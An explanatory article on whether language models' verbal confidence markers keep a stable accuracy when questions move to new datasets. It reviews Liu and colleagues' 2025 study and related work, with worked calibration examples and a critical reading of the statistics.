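# Stability of verbal confidence markers in language models when questions move out of distribution

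## What is a confidence marker, and what would make it stable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often include words in their answers that indicate how far to trust them, such as "it is likely that", "I'm fairly certain" or "possibly". Linguists call such a word or phrase an epistemic marker. A patient who reads "this is probably benign" takes away something different from "this is benign". When a language model writes "probably", the word helps only if it corresponds to some fact about the answer, most obviously how often such answers are right. Since 2025, researchers have also tested a harder condition, which is whether answers that carry a given marker stay right equally often when the questions change.

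*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) divides confidence markers into weakeners, such as "I think" or "it could be", and strengtheners, such as "undoubtedly". It treats factive verbs like "know" and "realize", which presuppose that the claim is true, as a distinct group of strengtheners. Phrases that name a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", can be weakeners or strengtheners.

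Readers can also infer something about a model's confidence from an answer without a marker. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, therefore grouped all such answers together and treated the missing hedge as its own marker, the no-hedge answer. To get the other markers, they prompted the model to give its answer first and then add exactly one marker, and the same model later extracted the marker from each response. Without such an instruction, models seldom hedge.

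### Words, percentages and probabilities

A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "80% confident". Researchers can compare that number directly with the share of correct answers, but they must first assign a value to a phrase like "fairly certain".

Other methods don't use the model's own description of its confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a probability for the whole string. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that this probability concerns the wording and only indirectly the claim. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) give an example in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*: "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital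 of Rwanda is Kigali" make the same claim, but each wording gets only part of the probability. Companies that offer models over the internet also often withhold token probabilities.

Repeated sampling avoids the wording problem. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how many of the answers agree in meaning. This is also the usual way to estimate a model's internal confidence, meaning how strongly it favours its answer. According to Yang and colleagues, some of these methods require an extra 2 to 20 times the computation of a single answer, or more. A marker is appealing mostly because it adds only a few words to the response and reaches the reader as part of the answer.

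### Marker accuracy

To find out what a phrase is worth, one can count. Take a marker W, a dataset D of questions with known answers, and a model M. Let Q_W be the set of questions in D that M answers using W. Marker accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct:

$$\text{accuracy}(W, D, M) = \frac{1}{|Q_W|} \sum_{q \in Q_W} \mathbb{I}[M(q)\ \text{is correct}]$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the measure, call it "marker confidence". The name is slightly confusing because the formula doesn't measure how sure the model is.

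Suppose a model attaches "fairly certain" to 40 answers on one dataset and 32 of them are right, for a marker accuracy of 0.80. On a second dataset it uses the phrase for another 40 answers, but only 22 are right, for a marker accuracy of 0.55. Someone who learned from the first dataset that "fairly certain" answers are right 80% of the time would greatly overestimate their accuracy on the second.

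These accuracy figures are imprecise when counts are small, though. With 40 answers on each side, the drop of 25 points has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true drop could be between 5 and 45 points. Figures for rare phrases are even less reliable. If "unsure" appears once and that answer happens to be right, its marker accuracy is 100%. Liu and colleagues put the confidence interval at roughly 23 points for a marker with ten occurrences, 10 points at fifty and 5 points at two hundred. They excluded markers that occurred fewer than ten times from the analyses that compare individual markers.

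### Calibration and its error

Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy: of all the answers to which a model assigns 90%, 90% should be right. The standard measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, with similar assigned confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

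$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N the number of answers in all.

Words need one more step before the formula applies. The researcher builds a marker table, a list that gives each marker the accuracy it had on questions with known answers, and then uses that value as the assigned confidence on new questions. Here is how the sum might go for 100 answers on the second dataset of the example, with invented figures for two more markers:

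| Marker | Answers | Value in the marker table | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fairly certain" | 40 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| "possibly" | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| no-hedge answer | 40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The weighted average gap is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.15, or 15 points. The average uses absolute gaps, so overconfidence on one phrase cannot cancel underconfidence on another.

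ECE can be low even when markers are uninformative. Suppose a model answers 70% of a dataset correctly and writes "probably" in every answer. Its marker table has one entry, 0.70, and its ECE on similar questions is close to zero, but the marker is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. Studies of markers therefore also look at how widely the marker values spread within a dataset and whether the markers keep the same order, from least to most reliable, on another dataset.

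### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

In this research, a test is in-distribution when its questions are new but come from the same dataset as those used to build the marker table, and out-of-distribution when they come from another dataset. Liu and colleagues used seven datasets: BoolQ, StrategyQA and CSQA for general and commonsense knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics, MedMCQA for medicine, CaseHOLD for law, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. For example, a table built from 9,686 MedMCQA questions is tested in-distribution on 2,422 other MedMCQA questions, and out-of-distribution on questions from another dataset, such as 2,099 legal questions from CaseHOLD.

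The datasets in those tests differ in more than topic. Some have yes-or-no questions and others multiple-choice questions, and some are much harder than others. In-distribution questions can also vary in topic, since two random MMLU questions may come from law and physics.

Yang and colleagues, writing about machine learning in general, distinguish covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, from concept shift, in which that relation changes. If we treat the marker as the input and the correctness of the answer as the outcome, a marker is stable when the answers that carry it are right at the same rate, even if it becomes rarer or more common. For example, on a harder dataset a model might write "fairly certain" in 10 answers instead of 40 and be right in 8 of those 10. Its overall accuracy would fall, but the phrase would keep its value of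 0.80 and the marker table would still work. The table would fail if the model kept using the phrase but the answers that carried it were right at a different rate.

"Out-of-distribution" material may still have been in a model's training data, because companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and public test questions end up in it. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search of one large training corpus that flagged 27.7% of MMLU's entries as contaminated. GSM8K had very little contamination in that corpus, but 5.5% of its entries were flagged in a web crawl from January 2025. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit of Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU.

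It is hard to give a model input unlike anything in its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) did so by training a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then giving it stories with typos. Nobody can do the same with a commercial chatbot, so tests across datasets show what happens to a marker when the dataset changes, but not what would happen on questions unlike anything in the training data.

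### Three things a marker could match

A reader may understand "perhaps" as an even chance. The answers in which a certain model uses the word may be right 80% of the time. If asked one of those questions twenty times, the model may give the same answer nineteen times. These are separate facts about the word, and any of them could stay the same across datasets while the others changed.

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines perceived decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to a claim based on the response alone. Marker accuracy is the share of answers with a given marker that are correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) defines marker internal confidence as a model's average internal confidence across the sentences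 where it uses that marker on one dataset.

A model can be confident internally and still be wrong. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model trained on conspiracy forums that has absorbed a falsehood so thoroughly that every sample repeats it. If the model hedged according to its accuracy, it would have to write "I'm really not sure", which would misdescribe its internal state. If it hedged according to its internal confidence, it would state the falsehood firmly and mislead the reader about the world. Accuracy matters most to someone who has to act on the answer, but internal confidence can be estimated without knowing the right answer.

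### Earlier work

In the first studies, confident language mostly did not go with correct answers. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, put trivia questions to the Facebook chatbot BlenderBot. It answered about 5% of them correctly, and only 13.7% of its confident answers were right. They then trained a separate predictor to estimate the chance that an answer was correct, and had a modified chatbot reword its answers so that the confidence they expressed matched the estimate. The modified chatbot gave far fewer confident answers, and 38.9% of them were right. The training and test questions came from the same trivia collection, so they tested the method only in distribution.

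Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to attach a confidence to its answers in addition and subtraction, either as a percentage or as one of five words, each tied to a fifth of the scale. Then they tested it on new kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, the average gap between stated percentage and accuracy was 16.4 points, compared with 31.1 for a baseline that always gave the same percentage. On multiplication and division, the gap was 19.0 points, worse than the baseline's 8.5. Words performed about as well as percentages. Lin and colleagues describe the model as moderately calibrated under the shift, which seems fair for the first set and generous for the second. The training had fixed the meaning of the five words in advance, which is not true of the phrases a chatbot picks for itself.

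Zhou and colleagues placed confidence markers in the prompt before GPT-3's answer. Accuracy averaged 47% after weakeners (expressions of uncertainty) and 40% after strengtheners (expressions of certainty). In a common training corpus, they found that weakeners were associated with the answers on question-and-answer websites and strengtheners with the questions. Models may therefore reproduce how people use these phrases, regardless of their own chance of being right.

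The following year, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) turned to markers in the output in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They tested nine models on 284 MMLU questions with 49 prompts. Answers with strengtheners such as "I'm certain" were right only 53% of the time, but answers with weakeners were right 32% of the time, so the markers carried some information. Yona and colleagues compared the decisiveness of models' answers with the models' internal confidence, on a scale where a model whose decisiveness is unrelated to its confidence scores 0.5. Prompting models to hedge raised the best model's score to 0.70 on one dataset, but most results stayed under 0.6.

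### The case for consistency

Much of this work, including that of Yona and colleagues, judged markers by what people take them to mean. Liu and colleagues argue that this standard may be too strict. People disagree about what "likely" or "fairly confident" means, so there is no single human scale for a model to match. Nor does a model need to match one to be useful. If its answers with "possibly" were right 85% of the time on every kind of question, the usage would be odd, but someone could measure it once and from then on read "possibly" as an 85% chance of being right. Whether a phrase is reliable therefore depends on whether the model uses it consistently, and evidence that models and people use it differently does not settle that.

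Liu and Cohan apply the same reasoning to internal confidence. If a model wrote "perhaps" every time its confidence was high, the word would still be informative.

The argument is sound, but it depends on four conditions. Someone has to build the table separately for each model, using questions with known answers. Readers have to be shown the translation, or they will take "possibly" in its ordinary sense. The markers must also differ in meaning, because a model whose every phrase meant 75% would be consistent but unhelpful. Finally, the table has to hold for questions that were not used to build it, because readers need the marker only when the answer is not already known.

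## How much does a marker's accuracy change from one dataset to another?

Liu and colleagues built a marker table for each of seven models on each of seven datasets, then applied each table to new questions from the same dataset and to questions from the other six. On average, the accuracy listed in the table differed from the observed accuracy by 8.17 percentage points within a dataset and 17.73 points across datasets.

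### The models, the questions and the prompt

Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are available only through OpenAI's paid service. Anyone can download the other five: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral's Mistral-7B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in three sizes, 7B, 14B and 32B. (The paper's main text reverses these counts, giving two open models and five proprietary ones.) The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and larger models within a family are usually more capable. All seven models date from 2024 and were trained to follow instructions. Liu and colleagues left base versions, which lack that training, out of the main experiment because they used fewer different markers on BoolQ and CSQA.

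| Dataset | Subject | Answer format | Questions used to build the table | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | general knowledge | yes or no | 9,427 | 3,270 |
| StrategyQA | general knowledge | yes or no | 2,061 | 229 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | yes or no | 7,473 | 1,319 |
| CSQA | common sense | five options | 9,741 | 1,221 |
| MMLU | 57 exam subjects | four options | 20,000 | 14,041 |
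| MedMCQA | medicine | four options | 9,686 | 2,422 |
| CaseHOLD | law | five options | 8,396 | 2,099 |

GSM8K problems normally have numerical answers. Liu and colleagues turned each one into a yes-or-no question about a proposed answer, which was correct for half of the problems. In one problem, James sends a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The correct answer is 624, and the converted question is whether it is 223. A model that guesses will get half of these questions right, and a model can sometimes reject a wrong number as implausible without solving the problem. BoolQ questions usually come with a passage that contains the answer, but Liu and colleagues left it out, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

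MMLU has fewer than 16,000 exam questions of its own, and 14,041 of them were in the test set, so most of the 20,000 questions used to build its marker table must have come from the extra training file that accompanies MMLU. That file collects questions from other tests, which makes MMLU's in-distribution result closer to a cross-dataset one. The average in-distribution error on MMLU was 15.97 points, the highest of the five datasets for which the paper gives a separate figure.

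The prompt asked for the answer first and then a single marker, so the models had to answer before writing out any working, such as the arithmetic for a GSM8K question. Liu and colleagues also tried five variations of the prompt with two models on four datasets, and their measures of marker spread and order changed only slightly.

When a model failed to extract the marker from its own response, GPT-4o-mini extracted it instead. Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found most of the extractions correct, but they give no error rate. Liu and Cohan used a single model for all their extraction and compared it with human annotation on 300 samples. About 97% of the markers it extracted were correct, and it missed none. Extraction errors put answers under the wrong phrase, which tends to make the phrases look more similar in accuracy than they are.

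### Moving a marker table to a new dataset

Suppose a marker table lists "certain" at 0.90 and "likely" at 0.70. On a new dataset the model writes "certain" in 60 answers, of which 42 are right, and "likely" in 40 answers, of which 20 are right. The observed accuracies are 42/60 = 0.70 and 20/40 = 0.50, so the table is off by 0.20 for each phrase. Weighting each gap by the share of answers gives the calibration error:

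$$\frac{60}{100}\,|0.70 - 0.90| + \frac{40}{100}\,|0.50 - 0.70| = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20$$

A reader relying on the table would have expected 82 right answers out of 100, but the model gave 62. Answers marked "certain" are still more accurate than those marked "likely", by the same 20 points as before.

The size of the error is the same whichever dataset supplies the table. If the second dataset had supplied it (0.70 and 0.50) and the first had supplied the test questions, the table would have been too low by 0.20 for each phrase, and the error would still be 0.20. The direction of the error matters a great deal to a patient or a lawyer, though, because only a table that is too high makes wrong answers look safer than they are.

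For each model, Liu and colleagues calculated this error for all 42 ordered pairs of different datasets and averaged the results. The paper gives only these averages, so readers can't tell whether tables transfer well between some datasets, such as BoolQ and StrategyQA, and badly between others, such as medicine and law. The paper also gives no rule for markers that appear in the test answers but not in the table. Such markers should be rare within a dataset but may be more common across datasets, because models favour different phrases on different questions.

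The calculation above treats each marker as a separate bin. The paper's appendix sets the number of bins at N, "where N is the number of confidence predictions". N probably counts either the distinct confidence values or the answers, with the scale from 0 to 1 divided into that many equal slices. In both cases, markers with different values almost always land in different bins, so the result is close to the hand calculation. N is very unlikely to mean one bin per answer, because the errors would then be far larger than the published in-distribution ones. Even a marker with a table value of 0.80 that was right exactly 80% of the time would show a gap of 0.20 on each right answer and 0.80 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.32.

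Other software uses fewer bins. LM-Polygraph, a library for measuring uncertainty in language models, uses 20 by default (*Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*). If those bins are equally wide, markers with table values of 0.81 and 0.84 fall into the same bin, and an overestimate for the first can cancel an underestimate for the second. The same answers would then produce a lower error, so the figures of Liu and colleagues are not directly comparable with errors calculated from 10 or 20 bins.

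### Errors within and across datasets

For comparison, Liu and colleagues also asked each model, in a separate run, to give its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The last column shows the calibration error of those numbers on the same seven datasets. All values are in percentage points.

| Model | Marker table, same dataset | Marker table, other datasets | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
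| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.09 | 15.95 | 22.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.58 | 24.81 | 24.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.85 | 23.60 | 21.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.66 | 20.38 | 17.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.78 | 10.40 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.65 | 17.15 | 12.79 |
| GPT-4o | 8.55 | 11.84 | 7.56 |
| Average | 8.17 | 17.73 | 16.60 |

The error of the marker tables rose for all seven models when the dataset changed. This is the paper's clearest result, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with percentages. The error tripled for Qwen2.5-7B, from 7.85 to 23.60 points, but rose by only 3.29 points for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest error in both settings and Mistral-7B the highest.

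An average error of 17.73 points is large for anyone who wants to act on a marker. If the table lists a marker at 85% accuracy and its true accuracy is lower by that much, about a third of the answers are wrong instead of about a seventh.

### Are words better than percentages?

Liu and colleagues compare the markers with the percentages and conclude that markers do better within a dataset and worse across datasets. The within-dataset result holds for six of the seven models. The exception is GPT-4o, which has an error of 8.55 points for its marker table and 7.56 for its percentages. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the marker error as consistently lower.

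The comparison within a dataset is also uneven. The researchers built the marker tables from thousands of answers they had already graded as right or wrong, but took the percentages as the models stated them. If a model is right 70% of the time when it says "90%", the full 20-point gap counts against it, whereas if it is right 70% of the time when it says "fairly certain", the table lists that phrase at 0.70.

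A fair comparison would treat "90%" as another phrase and measure how often answers with that number were right. This would probably remove much of the percentages' error within a dataset, for the same reason it works for words. The lower marker error in the first column therefore shows the benefit of having answers with known correctness, and isn't evidence that a model expresses its confidence better in words than in numbers.

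There is also no comparison with a table that assigns every answer the model's overall accuracy, regardless of its marker. That table's error would usually be small within a dataset too, so a low error in the first column is weak evidence that the markers carry information.

Across datasets, the marker tables had a higher error than the percentages for six of the seven models. The paper calls these differences notable, but the one for Mistral-7B is 0.35 points, and the paper gives no margins of error for these averages. The difference is between 1.5 and 2.4 points for the three Qwen models and more than 4 points for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For Llama-3.1-8B, the markers had the lower error, at 15.95 points compared with 22.70 for percentages. Averaged over all seven models, the error for markers is 1.13 points higher, which is too little to support a general claim that percentages transfer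 better.

The marker tables still had an advantage in this comparison because they were built from thousands of checked answers, although from a different dataset, while the percentages used none. Even so, for someone with no checked answers from the new field, a table built on another dataset was on average no better than asking the model for a percentage.

### How much of this is chance?

The figures in a marker table are estimates, and many come from a small number of answers. In one example from the paper, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers on StrategyQA. Of these, 20 were right, so Liu and colleagues put the phrase at 64.52%. The usual measure of how far such an estimate tends to stray from the true value is its standard error. For an accuracy p estimated from n answers it is

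$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error here is 0.086. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy, so GPT-4o's true accuracy when it says "fairly certain" on questions of this kind could be anywhere from 48% to 81%.

For a marker that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 0.13 at 10 uses, 0.06 at 50 and 0.04 at 100. Liu and colleagues give an interval of 23 points for 10 uses. That is consistent with the standard error above if 23 points is the distance from the estimate to one end of the interval, which would make the full interval about 46 points wide.

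When calculating calibration errors, Liu and colleagues kept even the markers with fewer than 10 uses, reasoning that nearly every test answer needs a value from the table and that rare phrases affect few answers. That is sensible, but chance still raises the calibration error because the formula counts every gap as positive. For example, if a marker is right 80% of the time on every dataset and appears 40 times in the questions used to build the table and 10 times in the test set, the expected gap between its two accuracy estimates is about 11 points. StrategyQA, with only 229 test questions, must contain many markers with counts this low.

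Some of the 8.17 points within a dataset is therefore sampling error. The 17.73 points across datasets include the same kind of error, so the difference between the two, 9.56 points, is a better rough estimate of the effect of changing datasets.

### The movement of a single marker

Calibration error combines all of a model's markers. To measure each marker separately, Liu and colleagues took every marker that a model used on all seven datasets and divided the standard deviation of its seven accuracies by their mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. In the worked example, "certain" has accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, so the mean is 0.80, the standard deviation is 0.10, and the coefficient is 12.5%. A marker with the same accuracy on every dataset would have a coefficient of 0%.

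The coefficient of variation averaged 23.43% across the seven models. For a marker that is right 75% of the time on average, this corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 18 points, so accuracies of 57% on one dataset and 93% on another would not be unusual. GPT-4o had the lowest variation, 15.72%, and Qwen2.5-7B the highest, 31.29%. The markers' accuracies mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset.

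The same statistic also measures how much accuracy differs between markers within one dataset. Here a higher value is better, at least up to a point, because markers have to differ to be useful. The average was 19.84%, which Liu and colleagues consider low. They wanted some markers to have accuracies near 0% and others near 100%, but only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had any marker below 10%.

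Expecting a marker's accuracy to fall below 10% is too strict on these datasets, because a model that guesses will still get half of the yes-or-no questions right, and a fifth or a quarter of the multiple-choice questions. To bring a marker below 10%, the model would have to do worse than guessing on some questions and use the marker for only those answers. A fairer test is whether accuracy for the weakest hedges is close to the guessing rate, which the paper doesn't address.

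The check with stricter filters is more informative. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only markers that appeared at least 50 times, and then only those that appeared at least 100 times. The table compares the original minimum of 10 uses with the minimum of 100. The last two columns give the rank agreement, which measures whether the markers keep their order.

| Model | Variation across datasets, 10+ uses | 100+ uses | Spread within a dataset, 10+ uses | 100+ uses | Rank agreement, 10+ uses | 100+ uses |
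|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.8% | 23.4% | 20.5% | 8.6% | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 26.3% | 21.0% | 9.7% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 29.3% | 22.4% | 15.4% | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 21.3% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0% | 22.4% | 20.6% | 11.4% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
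| GPT-4o | 15.7% | 16.9% | 14.3% | 7.3% | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Average | 23.4% | 23.9% | 19.8% | 12.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the filter at 10, chance could explain much of the variation across datasets. A perfectly stable marker with an accuracy of 0.80 and only 10 uses on each dataset would show a variation of around 15%, about as much as GPT-4o's markers did. At 100 uses, chance alone would produce only about 5%. But raising the filter did not lower the measured average, which was 23.43% at 10, 23.84% at 50 and 23.90% at 100. Rare phrases therefore do not explain the instability, and this is the strongest evidence in the paper that marker accuracy really does change between datasets.

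The spread within a dataset fell from 19.84% to 13.75% and then to 12.24%. The paper describes it as still high, which is inconsistent with these figures and with the paper's own criticism that the values are too close together. Some of the original spread probably came from sampling error in rare markers, and common phrases may also be more alike in accuracy than rare ones.

Among common markers, accuracy varies about twice as much across datasets (23.90%) as it does across phrases (12.24%), and the variation across datasets is larger for each of the seven models. The two averages don't cover exactly the same markers, since the first includes only those that appear in every dataset. Even so, a reader could often judge the chance of a right answer better by knowing which dataset a question comes from than by knowing whether the model wrote "probably" or "quite certainly".

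### Do markers keep their order?

A reader could still use markers whose accuracy changes between datasets if their ranking by accuracy stayed the same. A doctor might not know how often "likely" answers are right in a new field, but she could check them before the "certain" ones. This would succeed in the worked example because "certain" answers are more accurate than "likely" ones on both datasets.

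Liu and colleagues used Spearman correlation to test whether markers keep the same accuracy ranking from one dataset to another. For each pair of datasets, they ranked the shared markers by accuracy on each dataset and compared the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.21 (21.34% in the paper's notation). Qwen2.5-32B had the highest correlation, 0.37, and Mistral-7B the lowest, 0.11.

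These values are hard to interpret because small errors in measured accuracy can swap the order of two markers with similar accuracy. Suppose one phrase is right 75% of the time and another 85%. With 10 uses of each, the weaker phrase will appear more accurate in about 20% of samples, and the two will tie in almost as many. With 100 uses of each, the weaker phrase will appear more accurate in only about 3%. A model with a perfectly stable order would therefore still have a rank agreement well below 1 if many of its markers had few uses.

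On average, the rank agreement did not change under the stricter filter. It should have risen if sampling error were the whole explanation, but the common markers also lie closer together, which makes their order harder to measure and may have offset the benefit of lower sampling error. The ranking of the models on this measure is not reliable, because individual results changed a lot under the stricter filter. Mistral-7B went from last place to third, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.11 to −0.10.

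The number of markers also limits how precise the rank correlations are. Each model had more than ten shared markers at the filter of 10, but the paper gives no count for the filter of 100. With ten markers, a single rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.33 when the two orders are unrelated. Averaging over 21 pairs of datasets reduces this error, but by less than averaging 21 independent correlations would, because each dataset appears in six of the pairs.

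Liu and Cohan also object to the 2025 paper's use of a plain average to combine correlations, which they consider statistically unsound. They use Ronald Fisher's method, which stretches the scale near 1 and −1 before averaging. For example, the plain average of 0.9 and −0.4 is 0.25, while Fisher's method gives 0.48. Their own study found much higher rank agreement, but for internal confidence instead of accuracy.

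The evidence on order is weaker than the evidence on values. A low correlation from so few, closely spaced markers doesn't prove that the order is random, but it also gives readers no reason to rely on the order of a model's phrases in a new field.

### Are stronger models steadier?

Liu and colleagues compared each model's average accuracy over the seven datasets with the stability of its markers. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.88 with variation across datasets and 0.75 with rank agreement. This suggests that models that answer more questions correctly also use their markers more consistently.

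Both correlations are based on only seven models. A standard 95% interval for the first runs from about −0.98 to −0.38, so some relationship is likely, but its strength is very uncertain. The interval for the second runs from roughly 0 to 0.96, so it barely excludes zero, if at all. The models are also not independent, because three are Qwen2.5 models and two are versions of GPT-4o.

The measure may also account for part of the first correlation. The coefficient of variation divides the standard deviation by the mean, so the same spread in accuracy gives a smaller coefficient for a more accurate model. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points gives a coefficient of 0.20 when average accuracy is 50%, but only 0.11 when it is 90%. A more accurate model's markers also have less room to vary, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

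Comparisons within a family avoid some of these problems, since the models share much of their design and training. The calibration error across datasets, which isn't divided by the mean, was 23.60 points for Qwen2.5 7B, 20.38 for the 14B version and 10.40 for the 32B version. It was 17.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 11.84 for GPT-4o. The larger model did better in every such comparison, so it is plausible that more capable models have steadier markers, though the sample is small.

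It is less clear how far the improvement has continued since 2024. Liu and Cohan tested newer models in 2026, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they estimated the internal confidence behind each marker, not how often answers with that marker were right. Even the steadiest models in the 2025 test, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o, had average errors of 10 to 12 points when their marker tables were applied to another dataset.

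## Why does the accuracy behind a marker move?

A marker's accuracy on a dataset depends on how often the model is right overall and how much more often it uses the marker in right answers than in wrong ones. A new dataset can change either. There is good evidence that the first changes, but the evidence for the second is mostly indirect.

### Base accuracy

The accuracy behind a marker can fall on harder questions even if the model uses the marker in the same way. Suppose a model writes "fairly certain" in 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones on three datasets of 1,000 questions each. On the easiest, it gets 900 questions right, so the phrase appears in 540 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and the accuracy of answers containing it is 540/570, or 0.95. On the second, the model gets 500 right, so the counts are 300 and 150 and the accuracy is 0.67. On the hardest, it gets 300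 right, so the counts are 180 and 210 and the accuracy is 0.46.

Bayes' rule gives the general relation. The chance that an answer with marker W is right is P(W | right) × P(right) / P(W), and the chance that it is wrong is P(W | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(W). Dividing the first by the second removes P(W):

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid W)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid W)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(W\mid\text{right})}{P(W\mid\text{wrong})}$$

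The odds of being right given the marker equal the base odds times the marker's likelihood ratio. For "fairly certain" the likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.30 = 2. At a base accuracy of 0.9 the base odds are 9 to 1, so the odds given the marker are 18 to 1, which is an accuracy of 18/19, or about 0.95. The table adds two more markers for the same imaginary model.

| Marker | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy at base 0.9 | At base 0.5 | At base 0.3 |
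|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fairly certain" | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| no-hedge answer | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "possibly" | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

If a model's base accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, answers marked "fairly certain" can stay 95% accurate only if the phrase's likelihood ratio (its rate in right answers divided by its rate in wrong ones) rises from 2 to 18. The model could still use the phrase in 60% of its right answers, but in only about 3% of its wrong ones. So a marker's accuracy will fall on harder questions unless the model becomes much more selective about using it.

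Real markers have likelihood ratios closer to 1 than those in the table. Among common markers, the standard deviation of accuracy within a dataset was about 12% of the mean. If base accuracy and the mean are both 0.70, a marker one standard deviation above the mean has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and a marker one standard deviation below has a ratio of about 0.7. The dataset can matter more than the marker, because raising base accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by six.

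For each marker that a model used on all seven datasets, Liu and colleagues correlated the marker's accuracy with the model's base accuracy across the datasets, then averaged the correlations over markers. The mean across models was 0.76 (reported as 75.69%), ranging from 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini. It was 0.87 for markers with at least 50 uses and 0.83 for those with at least 100.

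The paper correctly interprets these high values as a sign that marker accuracy is fragile because it follows base accuracy. Another passage takes them as support for a link between a model's performance and its ability to use markers, but the correlation compares datasets, not models, and a model whose markers kept the same accuracy on every dataset would have a correlation near zero.

Part of the correlation arises because base accuracy is the weighted average of the accuracies of all markers, so the accuracy of a phrase that appears in 80% of answers has to follow it closely. This, along with smaller sampling error, may be why the correlation is higher for common markers. Comparing each marker's accuracy with that of the model's other answers would avoid the problem. Still, the formula predicts a strong link, and the correlation is above 0.6 for all seven models. Liu and Cohan also found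 that the internal confidence behind a marker tends to rise with accuracy on a dataset, with correlations above 0.6 for seven of their 13 models.

### Changes in how the model uses a marker

Changes in base accuracy cannot explain why markers change order. All markers on a dataset share the same base odds, so the marker with the higher likelihood ratio always has the higher accuracy, as in every column of the table. If only base accuracy changed, the true rank agreement between datasets would be 1, but the measured average was 0.21.

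Sampling error accounts for some of the difference, especially on easy datasets, where marker accuracies bunch near 1. At a base accuracy of 0.9, "fairly certain" and the no-hedge answer are 5 points apart (0.95 and 0.90). With 100 uses of each, the less accurate one will look more accurate in about 8% of samples. At a base accuracy of 0.5, they are 17 points apart, and the order reverses in fewer than 1% of samples.

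Sampling error probably doesn't explain everything, though. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for. For markers with at least 100 uses, base accuracy accounts for about two thirds of the variation across datasets, or somewhat more. Sampling error would account for about another 6% for a marker that is right 75% of the time. That leaves up to a quarter of the variation, which changes in likelihood ratios could explain. This estimate is rough, partly because the relation between base accuracy and marker accuracy isn't a straight line.

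Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to changes in which markers a model uses. They say a model has a stable "preference" for certain markers on similar questions, and that this preference shifts when the questions change. But a marker can become more or less common without any change in its accuracy.

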